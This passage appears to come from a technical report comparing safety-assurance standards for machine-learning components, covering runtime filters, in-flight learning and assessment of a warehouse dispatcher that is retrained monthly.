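| ASTM F3269 | Voluntary standard | The assured parts carry the safety claim | The complex function's unassured behaviour | Evidence for unchanged safeguards can remain useful |
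| EASA concept paper | Guidance | Yes, within its limited scope | Depends on the risk left after assuring the model | The changed model needs new assurance, because approval covers a frozen one |
| MIL-HDBK-516C argument | Researchers' proposal | The filter enforces the constraints | The network's choice of commands | Evidence for the filter can remain valid, but other hazards need a new check |

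The greatest disagreement is about learning during operation. Rowanhill and colleagues intend their argument to work even for a network that keeps learning in flight, because the filter checks the network's commands regardless of how it produces them. Under TR 5469, learning in flight would be acceptable only if the network had no effect on the safety function. But a network that learns to fly closer to the limit will make the filter intervene more often, and this increased demand on the filter points to level C.

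Monthly retraining avoids this dispute, since the dispatcher learns offline and stays fixed until the next update, but it still creates assessment work every month. TR 5469 advises developers to plan how they will assess updates from the earliest stages of design. For the warehouse, this would mean agreeing with the assessor beforehand which tests each new dispatcher must pass and which changes would require more than those tests.
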